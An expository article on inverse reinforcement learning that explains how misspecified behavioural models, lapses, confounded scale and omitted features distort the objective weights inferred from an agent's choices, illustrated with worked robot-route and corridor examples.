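# Recovering an agent's objective weights from its behaviour when the model of the agent is wrong

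## What it means to infer an agent's weights from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function. Most agents care about several things at once, such as energy and time, or their own payoff and the state of a resource they share with others. Often the observer only wants to know how much of one the agent would give up for more of another. The agent's objective weights are the numbers that express these rates of exchange.

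Researchers in several fields want to infer such weights. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health economists who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they choose treatments, and engineers who record expert pilots and drivers. They see only actions, and an action usually has more than one possible explanation. Somebody who keeps working late may put little weight on rest, or may be bad at guessing how long the work will take.

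### Where the question came from

Economists studied this problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory on choices alone. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought. This became the theory of revealed preference. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, place IRL in the same family, except that work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, while IRL looks at sequences of them, where an action's value depends partly on what it makes possible later.

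The control engineer Rudolf Kalman posed a sequential version of the problem in 1964. He asked which quadratic cost functions, if any, make a given linear control law optimal. Such a law sets the controls in fixed proportion to the system's current state. Meanwhile, econometricians were fitting utility functions to choices, and by the 1980s they had extended the method to people who plan ahead.

In machine learning, *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the first formal definition of the problem to Stuart Russell in 1998. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms require the agent's complete policy, while the third works from a finite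 set of observed trajectories, which Ng and Russell considered more realistic. They also found that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. The set includes constant rewards, under which every course of action is equally good. To choose among the rewards, they preferred the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This rule is sensible, but it is the analyst's choice, and nothing in the agent's behaviour supports it over another rule.

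### The decision problem and the weighted sum

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run: state, action, state, action and so on. The agent cares about the discounted sum of its rewards along the trajectory,

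r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets its patience. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

To get from a reward function to a short list of weights, the analyst assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = w₁ φ₁(s, a) + w₂ φ₂(s, a) + … + w_d φ_d(s, a)

Each feature φ measures one thing the agent might care about, such as fuel burnt or minutes lost, and each w is an objective weight. Ng and Russell also introduced the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and most later methods keep it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the assumption as making the search manageable and often representing the reward adequately. However, the analyst must choose the features, and any feature she leaves out gets no weight.

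*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals, such as the total fuel it burns and minutes it loses, with later amounts counting for less. Doubling every weight doubles every policy's return without changing how the policies rank, so an observer can learn at most the ratios between the weights from an optimal agent.

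### Why the observer needs a behavioural model

A reward function does not by itself imply any behaviour, so the observer has to assume how the agent's reward leads to its behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model and treats it as a function f that takes a reward and returns a policy. To infer the reward, the observer inverts f and works backwards from the policy to the reward. The observer cannot avoid the assumption by learning f and the reward together from the same behaviour, and the paper cites several impossibility theorems for that setting.

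Three behavioural models dominate the literature. Two of them use the optimal action value Q*(s, a), the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally ever after:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the world might go.

Under the optimal-choice model, the agent gives positive probability only to actions that maximise Q*(s, a). If several actions tie, it may choose among them with any probabilities. If the agent even once takes an action that is not optimal under some set of weights, those weights have likelihood zero, however well they fit its other choices.

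**The Boltzmann choice rule.** The agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The precision β measures how closely choices follow values. The agent picks at random when β = 0, and its choices approach optimal as β grows.

**Maximum causal entropy.** The agent maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

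E[ Σ over t of γᵗ ( r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the action probabilities in a state, −Σ π log π, which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. The number α sets the size of the bonus. The solution has the Boltzmann form, with 1/α in the place of β, but it uses a "soft" action value:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ α log Σ over a′ of exp(Q_soft(s′, a′)/α) ]

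The log-sum is a smoothed maximum. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the agent knows at that step. Gleave and Toyer explain that an ordinary entropy bonus on whole trajectories would also reward the agent for uncertain outcomes, which would make it look risk-seeking.

The Boltzmann rule and maximum causal entropy agree when there is only one decision to make, but differ when there are several. A Boltzmann agent values each action as if it would act optimally from then on, although it will not, while a maximum causal entropy agent accounts for its own future randomness and the bonus for that randomness. Skalse and Abate defend the maximum causal entropy model by suggesting that an agent with limited reasoning ability presumably avoids strategies that are highly sensitive to mistakes.

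Econometricians explain the randomness differently. In their dynamic discrete choice models the agent makes no mistakes at all. At every step each action carries a private bonus or penalty, drawn from a particular skewed distribution (the Gumbel), which the agent sees and the analyst does not, and the agent takes whichever action is best once it has counted that shock. Kang proves that, with the scale and mean of the shocks set suitably, this agent and the maximum causal entropy agent have identical policies, so that no log of states and actions can tell them apart. I find it hard to overstate how awkward this is

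 for an observer who wants to know whether an odd choice was a slip or had a reason behind it that she could not see.

### Three separate questions

Once the observer has chosen features and a behavioural model, whether she can trust the inferred weights depends on three things that researchers often conflate.

If the behavioural model is right, the weights are identifiable when unlimited data would determine them, and partially identifiable when the data would only narrow them to a set. Skalse and Abate call two rewards R₁ and R₂ indistinguishable when f(R₁) = f(R₂), where f is the behavioural model, which maps a reward to a policy. Every further observation then fits both rewards equally well. Potential shaping is a standard source of such pairs. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward and leaves the agent's preferences among actions unchanged.

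The weights that can be inferred from behaviour depend on the behavioural model as well as the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward if the agent chooses optimally, because every way of behaving is then optimal. A Boltzmann agent with a constant reward would choose uniformly at random, so a consistent preference for some actions rules that reward out. However, doubling all of a Boltzmann agent's weights and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. The scale of the weights is therefore confounded with β, and analysts usually fix one of the two.

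Practical identifiability concerns whether the available data are enough to infer the weights. For maximum causal entropy agents, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) uses one measure to assess both this and whether the weights can be identified at all. The measure is the curvature of the agent's optimal value as the weights move in a given direction, which reflects how strongly the policy responds to that change. The larger the curvature, the fewer demonstrations the observer needs to infer the weights in that direction. If the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

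The standard check is a parameter recovery test. The analyst chooses a set of weights, simulates an agent with those weights to produce as much data as the real study will provide, fits the model to the data and compares the estimates with the chosen weights. She repeats this across the range of plausible values. Widely scattered estimates suggest that there is too little data, and if the estimates of two parameters rise and fall together, the parameters are probably confounded. Because the same behavioural model generates and fits the data, even perfect recovery is not evidence that real agents follow that model. To learn how a wrong model would affect the estimates, the analyst has to simulate agents from one model and fit another to their behaviour.

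The inferred weights may be wrong if the analyst's model is misspecified, meaning that the true relation between objective and behaviour is not among those the model allows. Skalse and Abate write f for the model and g for the process that really turns rewards into behaviour, so the model is misspecified when f and g differ. They consider this practically unavoidable with people, since a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology.

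### What a wrong model converges to

A misspecified fit does not wander about at random. Let P(a | s) be the agent's real choice probabilities, P_w(a | s) the ones that the model predicts for weights w, and ρ(s) the share of the data that comes from state s. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly the prediction matches the behaviour:

D(w) = Σ over s of ρ(s) Σ over a of P(a | s) log [ P(a | s) / P_w(a | s) ]

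D(w) is zero when the two agree in every state that the data cover, and positive otherwise. The pseudo-true value is the w that minimises D(w), or the set of such values if there are several. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says that, under suitable conditions, this is what maximum likelihood targets when the model is wrong, and credits the result to Huber (1967) and White (1982).

Maximum likelihood picks the weights that give the observed choices the highest average log probability. With more data, that average converges to its expected value under the agent's real behaviour, and the weights that maximise this expected value are exactly those that minimise D(w). More observations therefore reduce the estimate's scatter around the pseudo-true value and shrink the error bars, but they don't bring that value closer to the true weights. Corrected error bars for misspecified models exist, but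 they too describe uncertainty about the pseudo-true value.

Bayesian methods have the same problem. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) cites a theorem of Berk (1966) that the posterior concentrates on the parameters that minimise the divergence when the source of the data does not depend on the learner's actions. A prior can slow this concentration, but can prevent it only by excluding those parameters.

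Because ρ(s) appears in the formula, the pseudo-true value also depends on which situations the observer sampled. Two studies that apply the same wrong model to the same agent can converge on different weights if one covers more of the situations in which the model fails.

A poor fit gives some warning that the model is wrong, but f and g can differ even when the model reproduces the behaviour exactly, with D(w) equal to zero at the wrong weights. This can happen because an agent's bias and a change in its weights may have the same effect on every choice in the data. No goodness-of-fit test on those data could then detect that the model is misspecified.

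### When a wrong weight does harm

Wrong weights may not matter if the goal is only to imitate the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is possible because the reward is a weighted sum of features. A policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert's earns the same return whatever the weights are, provided that the features include everything the expert cares about.

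A new setting removes that protection. Its options may trade the features against each other at rates that never came up before, so two sets of weights that agreed on every old choice can disagree on the new ones. If a weight had absorbed some bias in the agent's planning, there is no reason to expect the two to cancel again. Skalse and Abate find that, under each of the three standard models, the ambiguity of the reward is harmless if the reward is used in the environment where it was learnt, but that nobody can guarantee the reward will transfer to another.

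A reward that explains an agent's demonstrations can still generalise poorly to new tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines this in a toy domain with two expert policies. For every pair of discount factors tried, some reward reproduced both policies, but about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. That percentage will not carry over to other domains.

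The standard is even higher for an observer who wants to know what the agent wants, perhaps in order to help it. The person who keeps working late may need a better estimate of how long the work takes. A helper who inferred a low weight on rest, because their model didn't allow for bad estimates, would offer more work instead.

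## A robot choosing between two routes: noise, confounding and a missing feature in numbers

This example, which can be solved by hand, shows how an observer can recover an agent's weights, fail to recover them because the experiment was badly chosen, or get them wrong while fitting the data perfectly. A delivery robot repeatedly chooses between routes A and B. It puts a weight of 0.6 on each unit of energy saved and 0.4 on each minute saved, and it follows the Boltzmann choice rule with precision β = 1. The observer knows the rule and can measure both routes, but she doesn't know the weights or β. All numbers about the robot below are invented or calculated from invented numbers.

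With only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes what statisticians call a logit model. Let ΔE be the energy that A saves compared with B, ΔT the minutes it saves, and p the probability that the robot takes A. Then

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = β (w_E ΔE + w_T ΔT)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A. It is zero when the robot is equally likely to take either route and grows as A becomes more attractive.

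### What one menu leaves open

In menu 1, route A saves 2 units of energy and takes 1 minute longer. The log-odds are 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the robot takes A with probability 0.69. A second robot with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and β = 1.6 has log-odds of 1.6 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1), which is also 0.8. This robot weights energy and time equally and chooses more consistently than the first, which gives energy more weight. Because both take A with the same probability, no number of choices from menu 1 can tell them apart.

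If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, every pair of w_E and β that satisfies β = 0.8/(3w_E − 1) fits menu 1 exactly, so the energy weight w_E could be anything above one third, up to 1. At w_E = 1, the robot gives time no weight and β is 0.4. As w_E falls towards one third, β grows without limit. The weight is therefore partially identifiable, but the remaining range is too wide to be of much use.

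In menu 2, route A uses 1 more unit of energy and saves 2 minutes. The true robot's log-odds are −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, a probability of 0.55, whereas the rival with equal weights would again have log-odds of 0.8. The observer can now solve for everything. Write a = βw_E and b = βw_T for the two coefficients that multiply energy and time. The menus give

2a − b = 0.8
−a + 2b = 0.2

so a = 0.6, b = 0.4, and β = a + b = 1.

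Menu 2 helps tell the two robots apart because it trades energy against time at a different rate. If the observer had instead doubled menu 1, so that A saved 4 units and took 2 minutes longer, both robots would have had log-odds of 1.6. In sequential problems, watching the agent in a second environment can serve the same purpose.

However, the scale of the weights is still confounded with β, and the observer got β = 1 only because she decided beforehand that the weights add up to 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this the β-reward scale duality and concludes that a claim about the right amount of randomness is meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward to people's choices between a language model's answers and then train the model on it. According to the paper, developers who tune the reward's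 scale and β separately waste effort, because only their product matters.

The duality also makes it risky to assume the same β for every comparison. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard reward-learning methods treat β as a fixed measure of how noisy people's feedback is overall. If people choose more erratically in some comparisons than in others, fitting a single β will tend to make the extra noise look like a weaker preference.

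*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that a language model picking one option from a menu follows the Boltzmann form, with a temperature τ that the user can set. Utility enters the choice probabilities only through the ratio κ/τ, where κ is the factor that converts utility into the model's internal scores. Even an experimenter who sets τ therefore has to choose the units of utility.

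### How much 100 choices tell

Two menus identify the weights in principle, but whether the estimates are any good depends on the number of choices and on how the menus differ. Fisher information measures this. Let y = 1 if the robot takes A and y = 0 if it takes B, and let x = aΔE + bΔT be the log-odds. The log-likelihood of one choice is

yx − log(1 + eˣ)

Its derivative with respect to a is (y − p)ΔE, and with respect to b it is (y − p)ΔT. Differentiating again removes y, and changing the sign gives the information matrix for one choice:

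p(1 − p) × [ ΔE², ΔEΔT ; ΔEΔT, ΔT² ]

The semicolon separates the two rows. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) derives the version for any number of options and shows that the matrices for independent choices can be summed. For large samples, the inverse of the sum gives the variances of the estimates.

For menu 1, p(1 − p) is 0.214, and for menu 2 it is 0.248. With 100 choices from each, the total is

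[ 110.3, −92.3 ; −92.3, 120.4 ]

The top-left entry of the inverse is 0.0253, and its square root gives a standard error of about 0.16 for the estimate of a. If the true value is 0.6, the observer's estimate would usually fall between 0.3 and 0.9.

Suppose she had instead chosen a second menu in which A saves 2 units of energy and takes 1.2 minutes longer. This is almost menu 1 again. It differs just enough to identify the weights, but the estimates become useless:

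| With 100 choices from menu 1 and 100 from the second menu | Second menu: ΔE = −1, ΔT = 2 | Second menu: ΔE = 2, ΔT = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a (true value 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Standard error of b (true value 0.4) | 0.15 | 1.52 |
| Total information (sum of the matrix's diagonal) | 231 | 227 |
| Information in the worst-measured direction | 23 | 0.33 |

The total information hardly changes with the nearly parallel menus, but almost all of it concerns a single combination of a and b, roughly the log-odds in menu 1, which the observer measures twice. She learns almost nothing about a change that raises both coefficients and leaves that combination the same. With a standard error of 0.84, she can't even be confident that the robot prefers to save energy. She would need about 28 times as many choices to bring the standard error back to 0.16.

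Researchers try to avoid this when they design choice experiments. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) describes the D-optimal approach, which picks the menus that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. For the robot, the determinant is 63 times larger with the good second menu than with the nearly parallel one. An E-optimal design instead maximises the information in the worst-measured direction, which suits an observer better if she doesn't know which trade-off will matter later.

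Both criteria are awkward to use because the matrix contains p, which depends on the weights the experiment is supposed to find. One remedy is to assume a prior distribution over the weights and design the experiment for that. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses a measure that depends only on the questions, so it can guide the design before anyone has an estimate. The same paper points out that adding unknowns can make an adequate set of questions inadequate. The robot's observer would face this problem if she added a third feature, such as noise, because two menus can't determine three coefficients.

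### The value of time

Transport economists have long run this kind of experiment on people to learn how much travellers would pay to save a minute, which helps decide whether a new road or railway is worth building. *Thresholds in choice behaviour and the size of travel time savings* (2014), for example, fits a binary logit model to a survey in which people chose between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between services.

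The value of travel time is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that any factor multiplying all the coefficients, including the unidentified scale, cancels from this ratio. An analyst can therefore find out what a minute is worth to a traveller without knowing how consistently the traveller chooses. For the robot, b/a = 0.67, so a minute is worth two thirds of a unit of energy, whatever convention the observer uses for the weights.

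The ratio is also easier to estimate than the coefficients. With menus 1 and 2, the errors in a and b have a correlation of about 0.8, so when the observer overestimates one she usually overestimates the other, and much of the error cancels when she divides b by a. The standard error of b/a is 0.15, but she would have calculated 0.31 if she had ignored the correlation. Some analysts make the value of time a parameter of the model, hoping for a better standard error. Hess shows that this doesn't change the fit, the estimate or its standard error when the coefficients don't vary randomly between people.

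The scale causes problems when an analyst compares groups. Suppose richer travellers care less about cost. If the analyst lets income change only the cost coefficient, the estimated value of time rises with income, as it should. If she lets income multiply all the coefficients together, she treats a difference in what people want as a difference in how noisily they choose. Income then cancels out of the ratio of the time and cost coefficients, so in Hess's example the model gives rich and poor travellers the same value of time by construction.

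*Nested logit* (2026) describes a similar mistake in models that group travel options by mode, such as car and rail. If each mode has its own scale factor but the analyst uses one cost coefficient for all of them, she can end up assuming, with no reason in the model, that people value money differently depending on how they travel. The value of time within a single mode is unaffected. Hess and Train (2017) add that a parameter meant to capture differences in scale between people also picks up any other correlation between their tastes, so reading it as a measure of noise is unsafe.

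A ratio protects only against errors of scale. In the 2014 survey study, a fifth of the choices involved time differences of two minutes or less, and two models with a threshold for small time savings fitted significantly better than one that counted every minute equally. If people barely notice such small savings, their value of time depends on the size of the saving, so no single ratio describes it.

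The estimated weight on time also depends on how the analyst measures time. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) fits a route-choice model to GPS records of car trips and estimates the value of time from the ratio of the time and distance coefficients. The time coefficient was 1.89 with link times from GPS and 2.39 with free-flow times, which assume an empty road. According to the paper, free-flow times understate how long trips really take. Each free-flow minute represents more than a minute of driving, so it gets a larger weight.

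### Choices made at random

So far the observer has had the right model. Now suppose that 20% of the time the robot picks a route by tossing a coin. Psychologists call such choices lapses. The probability of A becomes 0.8p + 0.1, which is 0.652 in menu 1 and 0.540 in menu 2. The observer doesn't know about the lapses and fits the ordinary logit model. She finds log-odds of 0.628 and 0.160, and solves the same two equations as before to get a = 0.472 and b = 0.316.

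The observer therefore estimates β at about 0.79 instead of 1, but her estimate of the energy weight is 0.599, almost exactly right. The lapses shrink both log-odds by about a fifth, which has nearly the same effect as lowering β. This is the best case for a misspecified model, because almost all the error is in β, which the observer may not care about. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* warns of the corresponding error in perception experiments, where leaving lapses out of the model may bias the estimate of a person's sensitivity to the stimulus.

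The observer still recovers the energy weight only because both menus are fairly balanced. However strongly the robot prefers A, its lapses keep the probability of choosing A below 0.9, and so the log-odds below 2.2. If the differences between the routes in menu 1 were ten times larger, A would save 20 units of energy and take 10 minutes longer. The log-odds of A would be 8 without lapses but 2.19 with them. The observer would then estimate β at 0.38 and the energy weight at 0.53. Lapses would remove most of the log-odds in menu 1 but only a fifth in menu 2, so the two errors would no longer cancel.

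In both cases her model fits perfectly, because it has two coefficients and only two menus to fit. An easy choice would reveal the problem. If A saves 5 units of energy and 5 minutes, the model she fitted to the original menus predicts that the robot will take the worse route 2% of the time, but the real robot does so more than 10% of the time. *Psychophysical measurements in children* recommends similar easy trials, called catch trials, for experiments on children's perception. It also notes that the best achievable score in a two-choice task is 100% minus half the lapse rate, so a person who lapses on 5% of trials levels off at 97.5%.

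Adding a noise parameter doesn't always solve the problem, because the noise can still interfere with the other estimates. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues ran a parameter recovery test on a task in which people press one of two buttons and learn which one gives a reward more often. Their simulated agents had a learning rate, which sets how far each outcome moves the agent's estimate, and an error rate, which is the probability of pressing the button the agent had not decided on. They simulated 60 participants with 300 trials each for every combination of the two rates.

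Estimates of the error rate had negligible bias. Estimates of learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 were accurate when the error rate was below about 0.4, but biased when it was higher. For most true learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate barely changed with the true rate and depended mainly on the error rate.

The agents' update rule explains the failure at high rates. The new estimate is (1 − λ) times the old one plus λ times the latest outcome, where λ is the learning rate and the outcome is 0 or 1. The agent then picks the button its estimate favours. When λ is above one half, the latest outcome outweighs everything before it, so an agent with λ = 0.6 and one with λ = 0.9 make identical decisions. More trials wouldn't distinguish them, just as more choices from menu 1 don't help with the robot.

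Ostwald and colleagues also tested a task in which people judge which of two patterns has the higher contrast. The agent could err by seeing the patterns poorly or by pressing the wrong button, and the fit sometimes attributed part of one kind of error to the other.

Other recovery tests have found similar problems. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), simulated participants mix a reward-learning rule with a second rule, and the fit uses their first 150 trials. When the weight on reward is low, both that weight and the learning rate can be hard to recover, even though the analyst fits the right family of models and knows the noise level. An agent that hardly uses rewards gives little evidence of how it learns from them. The fitting method can also make recovery worse. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks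 task* (2019) examines agents that gradually discount old evidence. When the fit only counted mismatched choices, the bias in the recovered discounting parameter grew with the noise in the agent's senses.

### A risk that nobody recorded

The robot again has no lapses, but route A in menu 2 now crosses a busy loading yard. Its dislike of collision risk lowers the log-odds of choosing A by 0.5, but the observer's data has no column for collisions. Menu 1 still gives log-odds of 0.8, while menu 2 gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Solving her two equations gives a = 0.433 and b = 0.067, so she estimates the energy weight as 0.87 and β as 0.5.

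The model fits the choices perfectly, but its estimate is badly wrong. The real robot would accept an extra 1.5 minutes to save a unit of energy, but according to the estimate it would accept 6.5. The robot turned down a fast route because it was dangerous, and the observer wrongly concludes that it cares little about time. Unlike the lapses, the risk affects only one menu, so it changes the ratio of the coefficients as well as their scale. With more choices from these two menus, the estimate would converge on 0.87, the pseudo-true value.

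Nearly parallel menus magnify this error as well as the sampling noise. Suppose the second menu is again the one in which A saves 2 units and takes 1.2 minutes longer, with the same unrecorded risk. The observer would estimate a = 1.85 and b = 2.9, which give an energy weight of 0.39 and a β of 4.75. The omission now makes the energy weight too low, rather than too high as before. She would conclude that the robot gives more weight to time and hardly ever makes a mistake, when it actually gives more weight to energy and chooses fairly erratically.

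A third menu can expose the error. Let A save 1 unit of energy and 1 minute, with no risk on either route. The observer's model predicts log-odds of 0.433 + 0.067 = 0.5 for A, a probability of 0.62. The true log-odds are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, a probability of 0.73. The menu tests the model because its features are the sum of those in menus 1 and 2. If the robot cares only about energy and time, its log-odds on this menu must equal the sum of its log-odds on the other two, whatever the weights are.

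She might still miss it. With 100 choices from each of the three menus, the gap of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.37, so she could easily mistake it for chance. She would need about 220 choices per menu for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, which is a lot of data to collect to check a model that already fits.

Even if she notices the gap, she doesn't know which menu is at fault. If she adds a correction to menu 2, she gets the right energy weight, 0.60. If she adds it to menu 1, she gets 0.77, and if she adds it to menu 3, she is back at 0.87. All three corrections fit the choices perfectly. If she adds no correction and fits one set of weights to all three menus, she gets about 0.73. To choose between these answers, she has to inspect the routes or offer the robot more menus.

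Even that won't help if risk always rises with the time saved. Suppose every minute saved brings a risk worth 0.25, because the fast roads are the dangerous ones. The observer would then estimate a time coefficient of 0.15 instead of 0.4, and an energy weight of 0.80. Her model would correctly predict the robot's choice from every new menu as long as the fast roads stayed dangerous. If somebody made them safe, the robot would start taking them much more often than she expected.

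Something similar may happen with human travellers. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (2023) needed an attraction coefficient for each route to explain its participants' choices. In every scenario, routes with more variable travel times had lower coefficients, so the paper conjectures that people were avoiding unreliable routes. It also suggests that people may be drawn to routes according to their capacity. An analyst who left out the coefficients would have had to explain those choices using only the features she included.

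*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research on route choice and warns that a flexible reward can absorb measurement errors, congestion and options that were never available to the traveller. Tran, Bui and Mai therefore want evidence from interventions, or from data whose true parameters the analyst knows, before anyone claims to have recovered a traveller's preferences. Accurate predictions of held-out trips aren't enough, since the robot's observer could also have predicted its trips accurately while the fast roads stayed dangerous.

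## One policy and the many rewards that explain it

Each of the delivery robot's choices affected only that trip. In a Markov decision process, an action also changes the state from which the agent chooses next, so the agent may take an action because it likes the action itself or because it likes where the action leads. Many different rewards will explain the agent's policy perfectly, even if the observer has the right behavioural model, knows how the environment works and knows the policy exactly.

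### Why potential shaping changes no choice

Let Φ be any bounded function that gives each state a number, its potential. Now add γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at every step. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the two terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Because γ is below 1, the term in s_T goes to zero as T grows, so the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so this changes the total reward of every plan by the same amount.

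The same argument works from any later state s, where shaping changes the value of every action by −Φ(s). An optimal agent ranks the actions in the same order. A Boltzmann agent keeps its choice probabilities, because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Kang proves the same for maximum causal entropy agents. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every Markov decision process.

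An invented corridor shows how this affects weights. It has positions 0, 1 and 2, and at each step the agent can move left, move right or stay, but it can't leave the corridor. Let γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = s, and suppose the analyst includes a "progress" feature equal to 0.9 × new position − old position. The feature looks like a bonus for getting to the far end, because it is worth 0.9 for the step from 0 to 1 and 0.8 for the step from 1 to 2, while steps to the left are worth −1 or −1.1.

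However, the agent loses 0.2 for each step it stays at position 2. An agent that walks from 0 to 2 earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62 on the way, then loses a discounted total of 1.62 by staying there forever, which leaves it with zero. An agent that never leaves position 0 also gets zero. The weight on progress could be 0, 50 or −50 without changing any of the agent's choices. Fitting software may still report a weight, but it will come from the starting guess or from a penalty on large weights.

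A feature equal to new position − old position, without the discount factor of 0.9 on the new position, is not a shaping term for this agent. It equals the progress feature plus 0.1 × new position, and that extra term affects behaviour.

### Every reward that fits a policy

For maximum causal entropy agents, Cao and colleagues describe the full set of compatible rewards. Let V(s) be the agent's soft value in state s, the smoothed maximum of its action values there. The probability of an action depends on how far its value falls short of V(s):

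α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

The observer knows everything in this equation except r and V. Cao and colleagues prove that she can replace V with any function v of the state and solve for the reward:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Adding γE[v(s′)] to both sides gives an action value of α log π(a | s) + v(s). Since the probabilities in a state add up to 1, the smoothed maximum of these values is v(s), as required, and the Boltzmann form returns the original policy. Each v therefore gives exactly one reward, and any two compatible rewards differ by a shaping term. Kang traces the same result for dynamic discrete choice models to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

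The corridor has seven pairs of a position and an available action, so it has seven unknown rewards. The policy gives only four independent probabilities, because the probabilities at each of the three positions must add up to 1. That leaves three free numbers, one value of v for each position.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s, a) = α log π(a | s). An agent with this reward values every state equally, so it has no reason to look ahead, yet it behaves exactly like the far-sighted agent the observer watched. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume this kind of short-sightedness.

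The reward is more ambiguous when it can depend on where the agent ends up. Skalse and Abate analyse this case, but Cao and colleagues do not. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery and a step to the right succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for trying and a reward of 1.25 for succeeding have the same expected value, so the agent behaves identically under both. Drying the floor would change the success rate, and the two rewards would no longer be equivalent.

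### When the weights are identifiable

A weighted sum of a few features is much more restrictive than an arbitrary reward, which helps. Suppose two sets of weights, w and w′, produce the same policy, with α known. By the result above, their rewards can differ only by a shaping term:

Σ over i of (wᵢ − w′ᵢ) φᵢ(s, a) = u(s) − γE[u(s′)] for some function u

The weights are therefore identifiable only if no nonzero combination of the features has the form on the right. If α is unknown, the scale of the weights cannot be identified either, as was the case for the robot when β was unknown.

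The analyst can check this condition before she collects any data. She makes a column for each feature, listing its value for every state and action, and a column for each state, listing the shaping term when u is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weights are identifiable if the columns are linearly independent. In the corridor, shaping takes up three of the seven dimensions, so at most four weights can be identifiable, whatever the features. Features that always add up to a constant fail the test, because a constant is a shaping term. For example, an analyst who gives one weight to moving and another to staying can learn only the difference between the two weights.

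Checking the features one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the analyst leaves out the progress feature and uses three that seem harmless: steps to the right, steps to the left and present position. The new position is the old one plus any step right and minus any step left, so

0.9 × new position − old position = 0.9 × right − 0.9 × left − 0.1 × position

The progress feature is back, hidden in a combination of the other three. Two very different agents now behave identically:

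| | Weight on a step right | Weight on a step left | Weight on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Walker | 9 | −9 | 0 |

The settler is rewarded only for being at the far end. The walker is rewarded for stepping right and penalised for stepping left, wherever it is. Starting from 0, walking to the far end and staying there is worth 17.1 to both. From position 1, every plan is worth 10 more to the settler than to the walker, so the differences in value between plans are the same for both. This holds for noisy agents as well as optimal ones.

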